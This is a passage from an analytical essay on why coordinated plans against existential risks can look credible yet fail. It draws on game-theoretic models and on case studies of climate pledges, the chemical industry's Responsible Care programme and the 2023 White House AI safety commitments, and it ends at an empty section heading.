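# Credible-looking plans that fail to deliver their goals in coordinated efforts to reduce existential risk

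## What counts as a credible plan that cannot deliver

A symbolic plan is one that reassures its audience but would not achieve its stated goal, whether or not its authors know it. Such plans appear in arms control, climate policy, pandemic preparedness and artificial intelligence (AI) safety, where governments, companies and campaigners have to act together because none of them can remove the dangers alone.

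Suppose ten states sign a plan to prevent engineered pandemics, meaning outbreaks of a disease made or altered in a laboratory. Each state promises to appoint a national coordinator, publish a yearly report and send a minister to an annual conference, and all ten keep every promise on time. But none of these duties applies to the laboratories that could build a dangerous virus or the companies that sell made-to-order DNA. Anyone who could have started such a pandemic before the signing still can, so the risk has not changed.

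An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Coordinated risk reduction means that several parties take on duties or limits together to make such an outcome less likely. Their plan can produce activity, changed behaviour or reduced risk, which are easy to confuse. Activity is whatever the parties do because the plan requires it, such as holding meetings and writing reports. Behaviour changes when the people who create the danger act differently, for example when a laboratory drops an experiment. Risk falls only when the catastrophe becomes less probable. The ten states produced plenty of activity. If they had banned a dangerous type of experiment, they would have changed behaviour too, but the risk might not have fallen if the researchers had moved the work to an eleventh state.

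### Two ways of falling short

An *insufficient* plan, such as the ten states' plan, would miss its goal even if every party carried it out in full. An *unkept* plan would reach its goal if the parties carried it out, but they will not. The ten states' plan would have been unkept instead if they had promised to screen every order for synthetic DNA, which would have been enough, but seven of them had never passed the necessary law. A reader of the signed text would have found nothing wrong with it.

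Let T be the goal, F the result if every party delivers in full, and E the result to expect given what the parties will actually do. A plan is insufficient if F falls short of T, and unkept if F reaches T but E does not. If F falls short of T and E is worse than F, the plan has both faults. The gap between T and F then comes from the plan's design, and the gap between F and E comes from its delivery.

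National climate pledges fall short in both design and delivery. Whether or not climate change counts as an existential risk, it is one of the few global dangers for which anybody can put numbers on the goal, the result if the plan is delivered in full, and the likely result. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the latest pledges, delivered in full, would still lead to 2.6°C of warming by 2100, and that current policies would lead to 2.8°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). If the goal is 2°C and current policies are a fair guide to what governments will do, design accounts for 0.6°C of the 0.8°C gap and delivery for the other 0.2°C.

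Pledges with nearer deadlines also fall short. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that, if fully implemented, they would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. The UN agency's scenario with the smallest possible overshoot of 1.5°C needs a 45% cut, so the pledges amount to between a quarter and a third of what it requires.

Global totals don't show which governments have weak policies and which have weak targets. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), summarising the same UN report, noted that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035. Those on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce anyway. So full compliance can mean that a government promised only what it was already going to do.

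### Honest failure, partial measures and fraud

Plenty of plans fail without being symbolic. In an honest failure, the people who adopted the plan had good evidence at the time that it would work, but something went wrong that they could not reasonably have foreseen. For instance, a vaccine may do well in early trials and fail in the last one. Whether a plan was symbolic must therefore be judged by what people could have known when they adopted it. Judging by the outcome would make every unlucky plan count as symbolic and let a symbolic plan pass as sound if good luck followed.

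A partial measure that is presented as partial is not symbolic either. If the ten states had announced that they were appointing coordinators so as to have somebody to negotiate with next year, the announcement would have been accurate. Whether a plan is symbolic depends on the goal its makers present to their audience, and this can be hard to judge because goals serve different purposes. The World Economic Forum's *How to “blink responsibly” on unrealistic climate goals* separates aspirations, which set a direction, from norms that help firms coordinate (on a common ship fuel, say) and from binding standards of behaviour. It classes the Paris temperature goal as an aspiration. Problems arise when a company adopts a bold aspiration and everyone else reads it as a standard. Air New Zealand formally stepped back from its own early climate goals while endorsing the airline industry's aim of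 net zero emissions by 2050, which the article describes as so distant that declaring it has no downside.

The UN reports every year how far the Paris pledges fall short, so a defender could argue that no attentive reader takes them for a solution. This is partly convincing, since a published gap reassures fewer people than a hidden one. It is less convincing when a government cites its own weak target at home as proof that it is doing its share.

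A plan is fraudulent if the people who wrote it knowingly say something false in order to mislead. Fraudulent plans are often symbolic too, but a plan can be symbolic without anyone lying. *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception* (Newig 2007) compares Germany's Summer Smog Act of 1995, as a model case of a symbolic law, with the country's 1983 ordinance on large combustion plants, as a model case of a non-symbolic one. Newig argues that symbolic laws are more than a trick politicians play on citizens, because they can also reflect some willingness among citizens to be deceived. If that is right, looking for someone to blame is a poor way to begin. Judging a plan by what it would achieve is also more practical, because outsiders can examine its contents but can seldom establish anyone's motives.

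### Why parties that want the goal still hold back

The signatories of a plan may all want it to succeed and still not do their part. Often the cause is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by leaving the sacrifices to others, so all end up worse off. For example, two states or companies, A and B, may each be developing a dangerous technology. Each can restrain its work or continue. Each outcome has a number for each party, and a higher number means a better outcome for that party.

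| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by continuing. A is therefore better off by 1 if it continues, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had restrained. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

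Now suppose A and B sign a plan to restrain themselves. The plan can fail in two ways without anyone acting in bad faith. If signing changes none of the numbers, each party still does better by continuing, so the plan goes unkept. Negotiators who expect this may settle for a text that both parties can honour while they continue, but that plan is insufficient.

The table gives 4 to a party that continues alone, but that number is doubtful when the risk is existential, because extinction would kill that party along with its rival. A party convinced that its own work would cause the catastrophe would rate continuing alone below 3, so its best response to a rival's restraint would be to show restraint too. If the rival continued, restraint would still score 0 and continuing 1, so distrust alone could keep both parties going. The original numbers fit parties that think the danger is remote, or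 that think their own contribution to it is small compared with the advantage of being ahead.

### Where the idea comes from

Sociologists described such policies decades before anyone worried about them in AI. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt policies and programmes that their surroundings consider proper, and that this improves their legitimacy and chances of survival whether or not the policies work. Where results are hard to assess, organisations substitute a category of activity for the result. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients". Meyer and Rowan called the resulting gap between formal structure and daily work decoupling, and did not consider it dishonest. They wrote that the confidence created by such display is "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation also work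 behind the scenes to make things come out right. They left open whether such organisations serve society better or worse overall. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke applied a related idea to disaster planning, using the term "fantasy documents" for plans to control what nobody knows how to control.

Environmental campaigners used the word greenwashing for presenting a company or product as kinder to the environment than it is. The stock example is the hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels, which also lowers the hotel's laundry bill. Later writers have been less dismissive of symbols. *Implications and conclusions*, the closing chapter of Frances Bowen's book *After Greenwashing* (2014), separates harmful symbolic environmentalism from the sort that may signal and coordinate real improvements. Calling a plan symbolic therefore doesn't establish that it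 does damage.

People debating AI then adapted the word. Safety-washing means presenting work or policies as making a technology safe when they do little to reduce its main dangers. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post by Adam Scholl on the web forum LessWrong, proposed the term for misleadingly presenting one's AI projects as helping with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One of its targets was a new company that planned to train AI models to use every API (the interfaces through which programs exchange data and commands) and described this as the safest route to general intelligence. Scholl compared such claims to Chevron's advertisements about a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company keeps in southern California, which costs far less than the advertisements. Scholl had confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but took the cost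 comparison from a book hostile to the company. He was less critical of the hotel notices, guessing that they do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up care about the environment.

A reader commented under *Safetywashing* that people working on AI ethics were already using the word in 2018, mostly on social media, so it probably spread in 2022 but was coined earlier. *Beware safety-washing* (2023), by Lizka Vaintrob, who had drafted a similar post before coming across Scholl's, lists some forms the practice might take. A company might choose whichever approach to safety suits it, say "safety" when it means that its product is inoffensive, or set up a safety team, show the team to journalists and give it little power.

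The charge then moved into general politics. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) directed it at the meeting of governments and technology companies that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, also used the word more narrowly, for work that passes off gains in a model's general abilities as progress on safety.

Critics also make this complaint without using the word. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and technology executives signed a nonbinding AI safety pledge. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reported the same day that critics were attacking it as self-policing. The critics could judge only the pledge's design, because nobody had yet had time to keep or break it.

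Accusations of safety-washing are harder to prove than accusations of greenwashing. A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* pointed out that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter added that making today's systems unbiased and civil may be relevant to making later ones harmless. Critics should therefore not treat every disagreement about method as a sham. Not all methods are equal, though, and a critic can still ask by what steps a measure would make the catastrophe less likely. Authors who cannot name any have a weak case.

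### Why existential risk is a hard setting

When a plan for an ordinary hazard fails, people learn that it was inadequate and write a better one. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that trial and error shaped human attitudes to danger, through long experience with wild animals, epidemics, earthquakes and wars. These were terrible for the people they struck, but humanity as a whole could try again. After an existential catastrophe, there may be nobody left to revise the plan, or nobody with the means to do so. Smaller accidents can give some warning if they share a cause with the catastrophe, but a plan that copes with them may still fail to prevent it.

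Success is also invisible, because when no engineered pandemic occurs, a plan that worked leaves the same record as a plan that did nothing. Suppose the risk is 1% a year and a plan either halves it or has no effect. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95% if the plan works and 90% if it does not. After ten such years, an observer who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should put the chance that the plan works at about 51%.

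## Why empty promises and serious ones look alike

A plan against a rare catastrophe may run for decades without a visible result, so outsiders have to judge the parties by what they do early on. The parties usually begin by signing something. A serious party intends to carry out what it signs even at some expense, while an unserious one intends to carry on as it would have anyway. Voters, investors and rival governments see only the signature, and they know far less about each party's budget and plans than the party itself does.

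Suppose 100 companies could sign a safety pledge and 30 of them are serious about keeping it. Signing is free and brings some goodwill, so all 100 sign. A company picked at random from the signers has a 30% chance of being serious, the same as before the signing, because the signers are the same 100 companies. Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that is equally easy to make whether it is true or false. The 30 serious companies told the truth, but their pledge was still cheap talk because the other 70 could make it just as easily.

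### When an act separates serious parties from the rest

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when an act carries information, using the case of an employer who cannot tell strong applicants from weak ones. A weak applicant is worth 1 to the employer and a strong one 2, and applicants know which they are. Each can acquire some amount of education, y, which costs a weak applicant y in money and effort and a strong one half as much. In this example, education does not make anyone more productive.

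The employer pays 2 to applicants with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Since any other amount would bring no extra pay, applicants choose between y\* and none. A weak applicant nets 1 without education and 2 − y\* with it, so doesn't study if y\* is above 1. A strong applicant nets 2 − y\*/2 with it, which beats 1 if y\* is below 2. If y\* is 1.5, for instance, studying nets a weak applicant 0.5 and a strong one 1.25, compared with 1 for not studying. Only strong applicants study, so the employer's rule turns out to be right and the employer has no reason to change it.

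The same reasoning applies to pledges. Suppose a party backs its pledge with some act and gains B if its audience then believes it. The act sets a serious party back by C and an unserious one by D. It separates the two kinds when C is at most B and D is greater than B, because an unserious party would then lose more than it gained, while a serious one would not. Such an act is called a costly signal. A lavish launch event that costs every company the same does not separate them, because either both kinds will pay for it or neither will. Opening a laboratory to surprise inspections is more promising, because it does little harm to a laboratory that follows the rules and a great deal to one that breaks them.

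Serious parties don't always gain from proving themselves, though. If half of Spence's applicants are strong and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Both groups end up with less than that when signaling is possible and y\* is 1.5. A serious company may likewise prefer to make a free pledge and be trusted as much as the average company, rather than pay for an expensive demonstration that would set it apart.

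Spence was also writing about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Governments and large companies often make commitments, so an audience can check how they acted on earlier ones, but only if somebody recorded whether they kept them.

### How likely exposure has to be

A free signature can still be risky for a party that does not mean it. Suppose credibility is worth 10 to a company and exposure as a fraud or a laggard would cost it 50. If the chance of exposure is p, an unserious signer gains 10 and expects to lose 50p, so it breaks even when p is 20%. Below that, signing pays. (This lets the company keep the 10 even after exposure. If exposure wipes out the gain as well, the threshold falls to 10/60, or about 17%.)

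Weaker scrutiny still has some effect, because credibility is worth less when many signers are unserious. Suppose all 30 serious companies sign, nobody wrongly accuses them, and credibility is worth 10 times the share of signers that are serious.

| Chance of exposure | Unserious companies that sign | Share of signers that are serious |
|---|---|---|
| 6% or less | 70 | 30% |
| 10% | 30 | 50% |
| 15% | 10 | 75% |
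| 20% or more | 0 | 100% |

If the chance of exposure is 10%, an unserious signer expects to lose 5. Unserious companies therefore drop out until the value of the signature rises to 5, which happens when 30 of them remain alongside the 30 serious ones. Each departure makes the signature more believable, and so more tempting to those still deciding. As a result, driving out the last unserious signers takes more than three times the chance of exposure needed to drive out the first.

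### Why both kinds of signer like vague wording

Critics can expose a broken promise only if it is clear what would break it. If a company promises to have an outside laboratory test each new model and to publish the results before release, critics can point to any model released without published results. Unserious signers prefer a vaguer promise, such as to take testing seriously, because they then have almost no chance of being caught breaking it.

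Serious signers often prefer loose language too. They may not know yet which tests work, and a precise promise could commit them to a bad one. They could also be accused of breaking a precise promise on a technicality, which could hurt them as much as a deserved accusation. And if they want many companies to join, they need wording that many will accept. So outsiders learn little about a company from the fact that it prefers loose language.

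Even a party with something true to report may be unable to report it precisely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender, who faces no direct penalty for any message, and a receiver who acts on the message. When their interests differ, the sender reports only the range in which its information lies. For example, suppose a company's level of care is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A regulator wants to give the company an amount of freedom equal to its level of care, and the company always wants 0.1 more than that. The regulator cannot trust exact figures, because if it did, a company at 0.5 would report 0.6.

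Two rough messages are still credible, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The regulator responds to each with the average of its range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the messages. Companies below 0.3 do better with the lower message and companies above it with the higher one, so all of them tell the truth. The dividing line is 0.5 minus twice the gap between the treatment a company wants and the treatment it deserves. Once that gap reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero and the company's messages carry no information. The gap is well above 0.25 for an unserious company that wants to be treated as a model citizen.

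More audits raise the chance of exposure, but under some conditions the threat of an audit also makes a company disclose less. Lyon and Maxwell found this in *Greenwash* (2011), using an economic model in which a company can publicise its environmental successes and keep quiet about its failures, while an activist group may audit it and punish selective disclosure. Say a company has one real success, worth 4 in publicity, and one failure it would rather not mention. If announcing the success alone brings a 10% chance of a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 5, which is more than the publicity is worth. The company may well announce nothing, and its audience won't learn about the success.

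### Responsible Care: a promise without penalties

Researchers had an unusual chance in the American chemical industry to compare firms that made a promise with similar firms that did not. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% in 1980. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

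*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) is the best-known study of the programme. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no standards for what firms should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

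King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. This let them compare how fast members and non-members improved.

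Members improved more slowly, by 0.045 a year. The difference was statistically significant but small, since the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4. A stricter analysis, based on how firms changed when they joined or left, also suggested slower improvement, but its result was not significant. King and Lenox therefore put more weight on the finding that the programme had not helped than on the suggestion that it had done harm. They added that members might simply have reported their releases more carefully.

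Over the same decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among firms outside Responsible Care and by about 2 among members. This is evidence against crediting the programme with the members' large improvement, though anybody who looked only at members might have done so. One explanation King and Lenox offered for the difference is that the programme turned critics' attention towards non-members.

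King and Lenox also found that firms with higher emissions than others in their industry were more likely to be members. Signing gave the audience no information in the example of the 100 companies, but here membership was a mildly bad sign. Spence's condition allows for this, because a company under attack may value credibility more than one that nobody has complained about. King and Lenox described membership as a "smoke screen" that made firms look alike and gave the worse ones some protection from blame.

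In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme would include outside verification. Both changes concern later years than the study covered. The industry also pointed out that the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. This shows that the programme was well regarded at the summit, but does not show that it reduced pollution.

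Economists had a more serious objection. Firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that affect their pollution with or without a programme. In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that this could bias the result in either direction. They added that the stricter analysis depended on the few plants that had changed status and on poor output data. A plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

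*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to measure the effect of membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Because firms chose whether to join, the analysis used factors that should influence that choice but not how much a given plant pollutes, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. The estimated effect of membership was a 15.9% increase in a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution, equal to about four years of the industry's average decline. The earlier working paper found increases of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But neither paper found that members had cut their pollution on average.

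For accidents, by contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66 per 100. According to their slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the larger estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The evidence for a benefit is therefore weaker than the 69% figure suggests.

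The slides give a plausible reason why one programme might have worked for accidents and failed for pollution. Accidents cost the firm itself money through liability and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them with closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals on the federal register were unregulated, so a firm could release them without paying for it. On this explanation, members kept the part of the promise that was in their own interest.

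From 2005 the association required its members to get outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents either. The certifiers checked that a firm had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. An unserious firm could get that sort of certificate too, so it was a poor signal of commitment.

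The programme did reassure people. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry set up Responsible Care than before. If the programme prevented accidents, some of this confidence was justified. The emissions studies, however, do not support treating membership as a sign of cleaner production.

### The White House commitments of 2023

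AI companies later made similar promises. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, when the White House described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The eight commitments covered matters such as testing models before release, sharing information about dangers, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking that companies kept them.

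Some of the commitments required little that was new. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a comment by the law firm Slaughter and May, pointed out that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the text did not specify what the testing should involve or who should do it. The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so it did not cover GPT-4.

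Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and checked them against public evidence from each company up to the end of December 2024. The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 had made essentially the same promises, so an observer could not have predicted from the signatures alone which companies would score highest or lowest.

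Other facts about the companies were more informative. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what these companies were doing before they signed.

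The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% in Wang and colleagues' summary and 23% in their detailed results. Palantir accounts for the whole difference. It is one of eleven companies with a score of zero in the summary, but it has full marks in the results table. Either way, most of the companies published nothing that showed they were keeping this promise.

High scores can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of those passed automatically. Every company got a point for belonging to a forum for sharing safety information, because all had joined a consortium run by a government institute. Even an unserious company can easily join a forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

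The scoring also gives a rough measure of how vague the commitments were. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on about a quarter of them, largely because of ambiguous wording. "Protecting children" was one of the hardest to judge. Meta got the point because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A journalist will struggle to prove that a company broke its word if two people with a shared rubric and all the documents cannot agree on whether it did.

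A company could get a low score without breaking its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights, since details could help a thief. But for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so complete silence was not necessary.

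It is even harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members and look at emissions from before the programme existed. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and scored them only once. A company with a high score might have done the same things without a pledge, particularly if customers wanted them. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising.

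Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that several people who favour such commitments called them a good first step, quicker and more flexible than legislation, and said they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. That is a reasonable case for making the promises, but policymakers can learn from a prototype only if they find out what happened to it. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies should report publicly, six months after signing, what they had done about each commitment and whether they had changed course because of it.

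## Why broad agreements tend to ask for little

A party may keep a promise only because the promise required nothing new of it. This may be true of the companies that scored well on the White House commitments, and of governments that comply with international treaties. In the early 1990s, scholars of international law noticed that governments kept most of their treaties even though few treaties had penalties for breaking them. Many concluded that punishment was unnecessary. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed this conclusion, arguing that governments choose which treaties to write and mostly write ones that will be easy to keep.

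They illustrated this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget are harmful. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras avoid music they would play badly, so the ones with less rehearsal time may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. She can't judge the value of rehearsing by counting mistakes unless she also allows for the difficulty of the music.

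Downs and colleagues call the counterpart of musical difficulty "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement moves its members from what they would have done without it. Because nobody can observe what a state would have done otherwise, Downs and colleagues suggest comparing what the treaty requires with conditions at the time of signing, or with the trend before it, and admit that both are crude. The choice can matter a great deal. If a country's emissions were already on course to fall by 10%, a treaty that requires a 12% cut has a depth of 12 percentage points measured from the level at signing, but only 2 measured from the trend.

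### How punishment limits depth

Downs and colleagues used a model of tariffs to show why deeper treaties need stronger punishment. In the model, two states each charge a 100% tariff when they do not cooperate, and they consider a treaty that would lower both tariffs by the same amount. They face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does best by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts, and no court can stop either from cheating. The only deterrent is the other state's threat to return to high tariffs for a set number of periods, during which both lose the treaty's benefits. The threat works if a state would lose at least as much from the punishment as it would gain by cheating.

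The larger the cuts a treaty requires, the longer the punishment for cheating must be, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. In the version of the model with the simplest formula, doubling the cut quadruples the extra gain from one period of cheating but less than quadruples the treaty's benefit.

But lengthening a punishment adds only so much, because states care less about losses that are further away. Downs and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.95, so a benefit one period from now counts for 95% as much as the same benefit today. With two periods of punishment, a cheat loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times what the treaty gives it in one period. With endless punishment, it loses 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ..., or 19 times. In their example, a 5% tariff cut needs two periods of punishment to hold, and even endless punishment can't sustain a cut deeper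 than 37.19%. Beyond that point, no threat of this kind is enough, because a single period of cheating brings in more than 19 times what the treaty gives in a period.

The 37.19% figure is specific to this example and is not an estimate for any real treaty. The general relationship is more robust and does not depend on the form of the punishment. A state could fine the cheat, shut it out of another agreement or detain its ships. The punishment need not be fair or match the offence, as long as the cheat loses at least as much as it gained by cheating. If governments cannot or will not threaten that much, they can still write a shallow treaty and comply with it fully. When they present such a treaty as the answer to a problem that needs a deep one, the plan is insufficient despite their full compliance.

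### Shallow and deep treaties in practice

Some Cold War arms control agreements clearly asked for little. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels. The Americans were not building any, and the agreement let the Soviets finish the ones they had started. The later SALT II treaty limited launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues also judged that the Montreal Protocol initially required shallow cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals.

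The Mediterranean Plan was an agreement to reduce pollution among the countries around that sea. According to Downs and colleagues, the negotiators got everyone to agree by dropping any meaningful restrictions on dumping, and they provided no way to enforce the minimal targets that remained. Pollution then increased. *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* similarly describes treaty texts of the period as either very narrow compromises or grand rhetoric that most states plainly did not treat as binding.

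In trade, by contrast, depth and enforcement grew together. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members used formal sanctions only once. The Uruguay Round of trade talks lowered many more barriers and created the World Trade Organization. In the same round, negotiators removed the veto and made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues doubted that governments would have accepted the deeper obligations without this change.

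Some deep agreements don't fit this argument. The START agreements cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40% without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues conceded that there was "no easy answer" to this, but suggested that the cuts looked deeper than they were because the political system that had built the Soviet arsenal was disappearing. That may be true, but it shows how much the argument depends on guesses about what would have happened without a treaty, since a critic could make a shallow treaty look deep by guessing differently.

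### Why deep agreements stay small

The tariff model takes the members of a treaty as given and predicts how much they can demand of each other. Economists also study the reverse question of how many countries will join if the members always demand what is best for the group. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce and concluded that, when many countries share the resource, such treaties improve little on having no treaty. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, sets out a simple version of the argument.

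Suppose ten identical countries each decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. If the countries act separately, each stops when another unit would cost it more than the 1 it gains, so each cuts 1 unit and the total is 10. If m countries form a treaty, each counts the benefit to all m members and cuts m units. If all ten join, each cuts 10 units and the total is 100.

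Countries decide whether to join before anyone cuts anything, and they know how the others will respond. A member that leaves reduces its own cut from m to 1, which saves it (m² − 1)/2. But it also loses some benefits. Its own cut falls by m − 1 units, and each of the m − 1 remaining members cuts one unit less, because the group now has one fewer country to care about. Total cuts therefore fall by 2(m − 1), and each unit was worth 1 to the leaver. Staying is at least as good as leaving if

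2(m − 1) ≥ (m² − 1)/2.

Since m² − 1 is (m − 1)(m + 1), dividing both sides by (m − 1)/2 gives 4 ≥ m + 1, so m can be at most 3.

| Members | Total cuts | A member's net benefit | Its net benefit if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

The ten countries would cut 10 units in total without a treaty and 100 with full cooperation. The best stable treaty has three members, who cut 9 units between them, while the seven outsiders cut 7. That total of 16 closes only a fifteenth of the gap. Each outsider gets a payoff of 15.5, compared with 11.5 for each member, and would drop to 14 by joining. Full cooperation would raise every country's payoff from 9.5 without a treaty to 50, but any one country could then get 81.5 by leaving.

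The limit of three stays the same if b or c changes. If the benefit of each unit doubles, for example, members cut more, so a member that leaves saves more but also loses more, in the same proportion. The treaty can therefore stay just as small when the problem is more serious.

The limit of three also depends on the constant benefit and quadratic cost, on the countries being identical, and on there being only one treaty. It assumes that the remaining members respond to a departure only by cutting a little less. If they could restrict trade with outsiders instead, leaving would be less attractive and the group could be larger.

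Larger groups can also hold if countries that leave can never rejoin and each considers what the others will do after it leaves. A group of four is unstable, as the table shows. A member that leaves a group of five should therefore expect another to follow, leaving only three. It would then get 15.5 as an outsider, compared with 17.5 if it had stayed, so the group of five holds. By the same reasoning, the next stable size is eight, which would bring total cuts to 66 in the example. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a different model and found that the number of countries that can sustain cooperation depends on the type of problem. Three can be too many for some problems, while even 200 would be a small number for others.

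### When asking for less achieves more

Members can also keep a group together by asking less of each other. Suppose they weight each other's benefits by w when they set their cuts, where w = 1 means counting them in full, as before. Each member in a group of m then cuts w(m − 1) units more than it would alone, and Harstad shows that the largest stable group has 1 + 2/w members. If w is 2/9, all ten countries join. Each cuts 3 units, for a total of 30, and gets a net benefit of 25.5.

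The broad, shallow treaty therefore beats the deep, narrow one by 30 to 16, and every country is better off under it. Harstad suggests this may help explain the history of climate agreements. Only 37 countries took on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, while nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which lets governments set their own. A broad design works better when many countries are worth attracting and few would join regardless of the terms. But a larger group can also sustain deeper cuts if members return to business as usual after any violation, because each member has more to lose if cooperation breaks down.

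All this supports modest agreements, but not the claim that they are sufficient, since a total of 30 is still 70 short of what the ten countries could achieve together. The comparison also depends on each unit of effort doing as much good as any other, wherever it takes place. That is roughly true of cutting carbon dioxide emissions, but less true of preventing engineered pandemics, because a single unregulated laboratory may be enough to start one. For a danger like that, asking for less so that everyone joins is worthwhile only if the shared minimum covers the work that could cause the catastrophe.

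### The managerial reply

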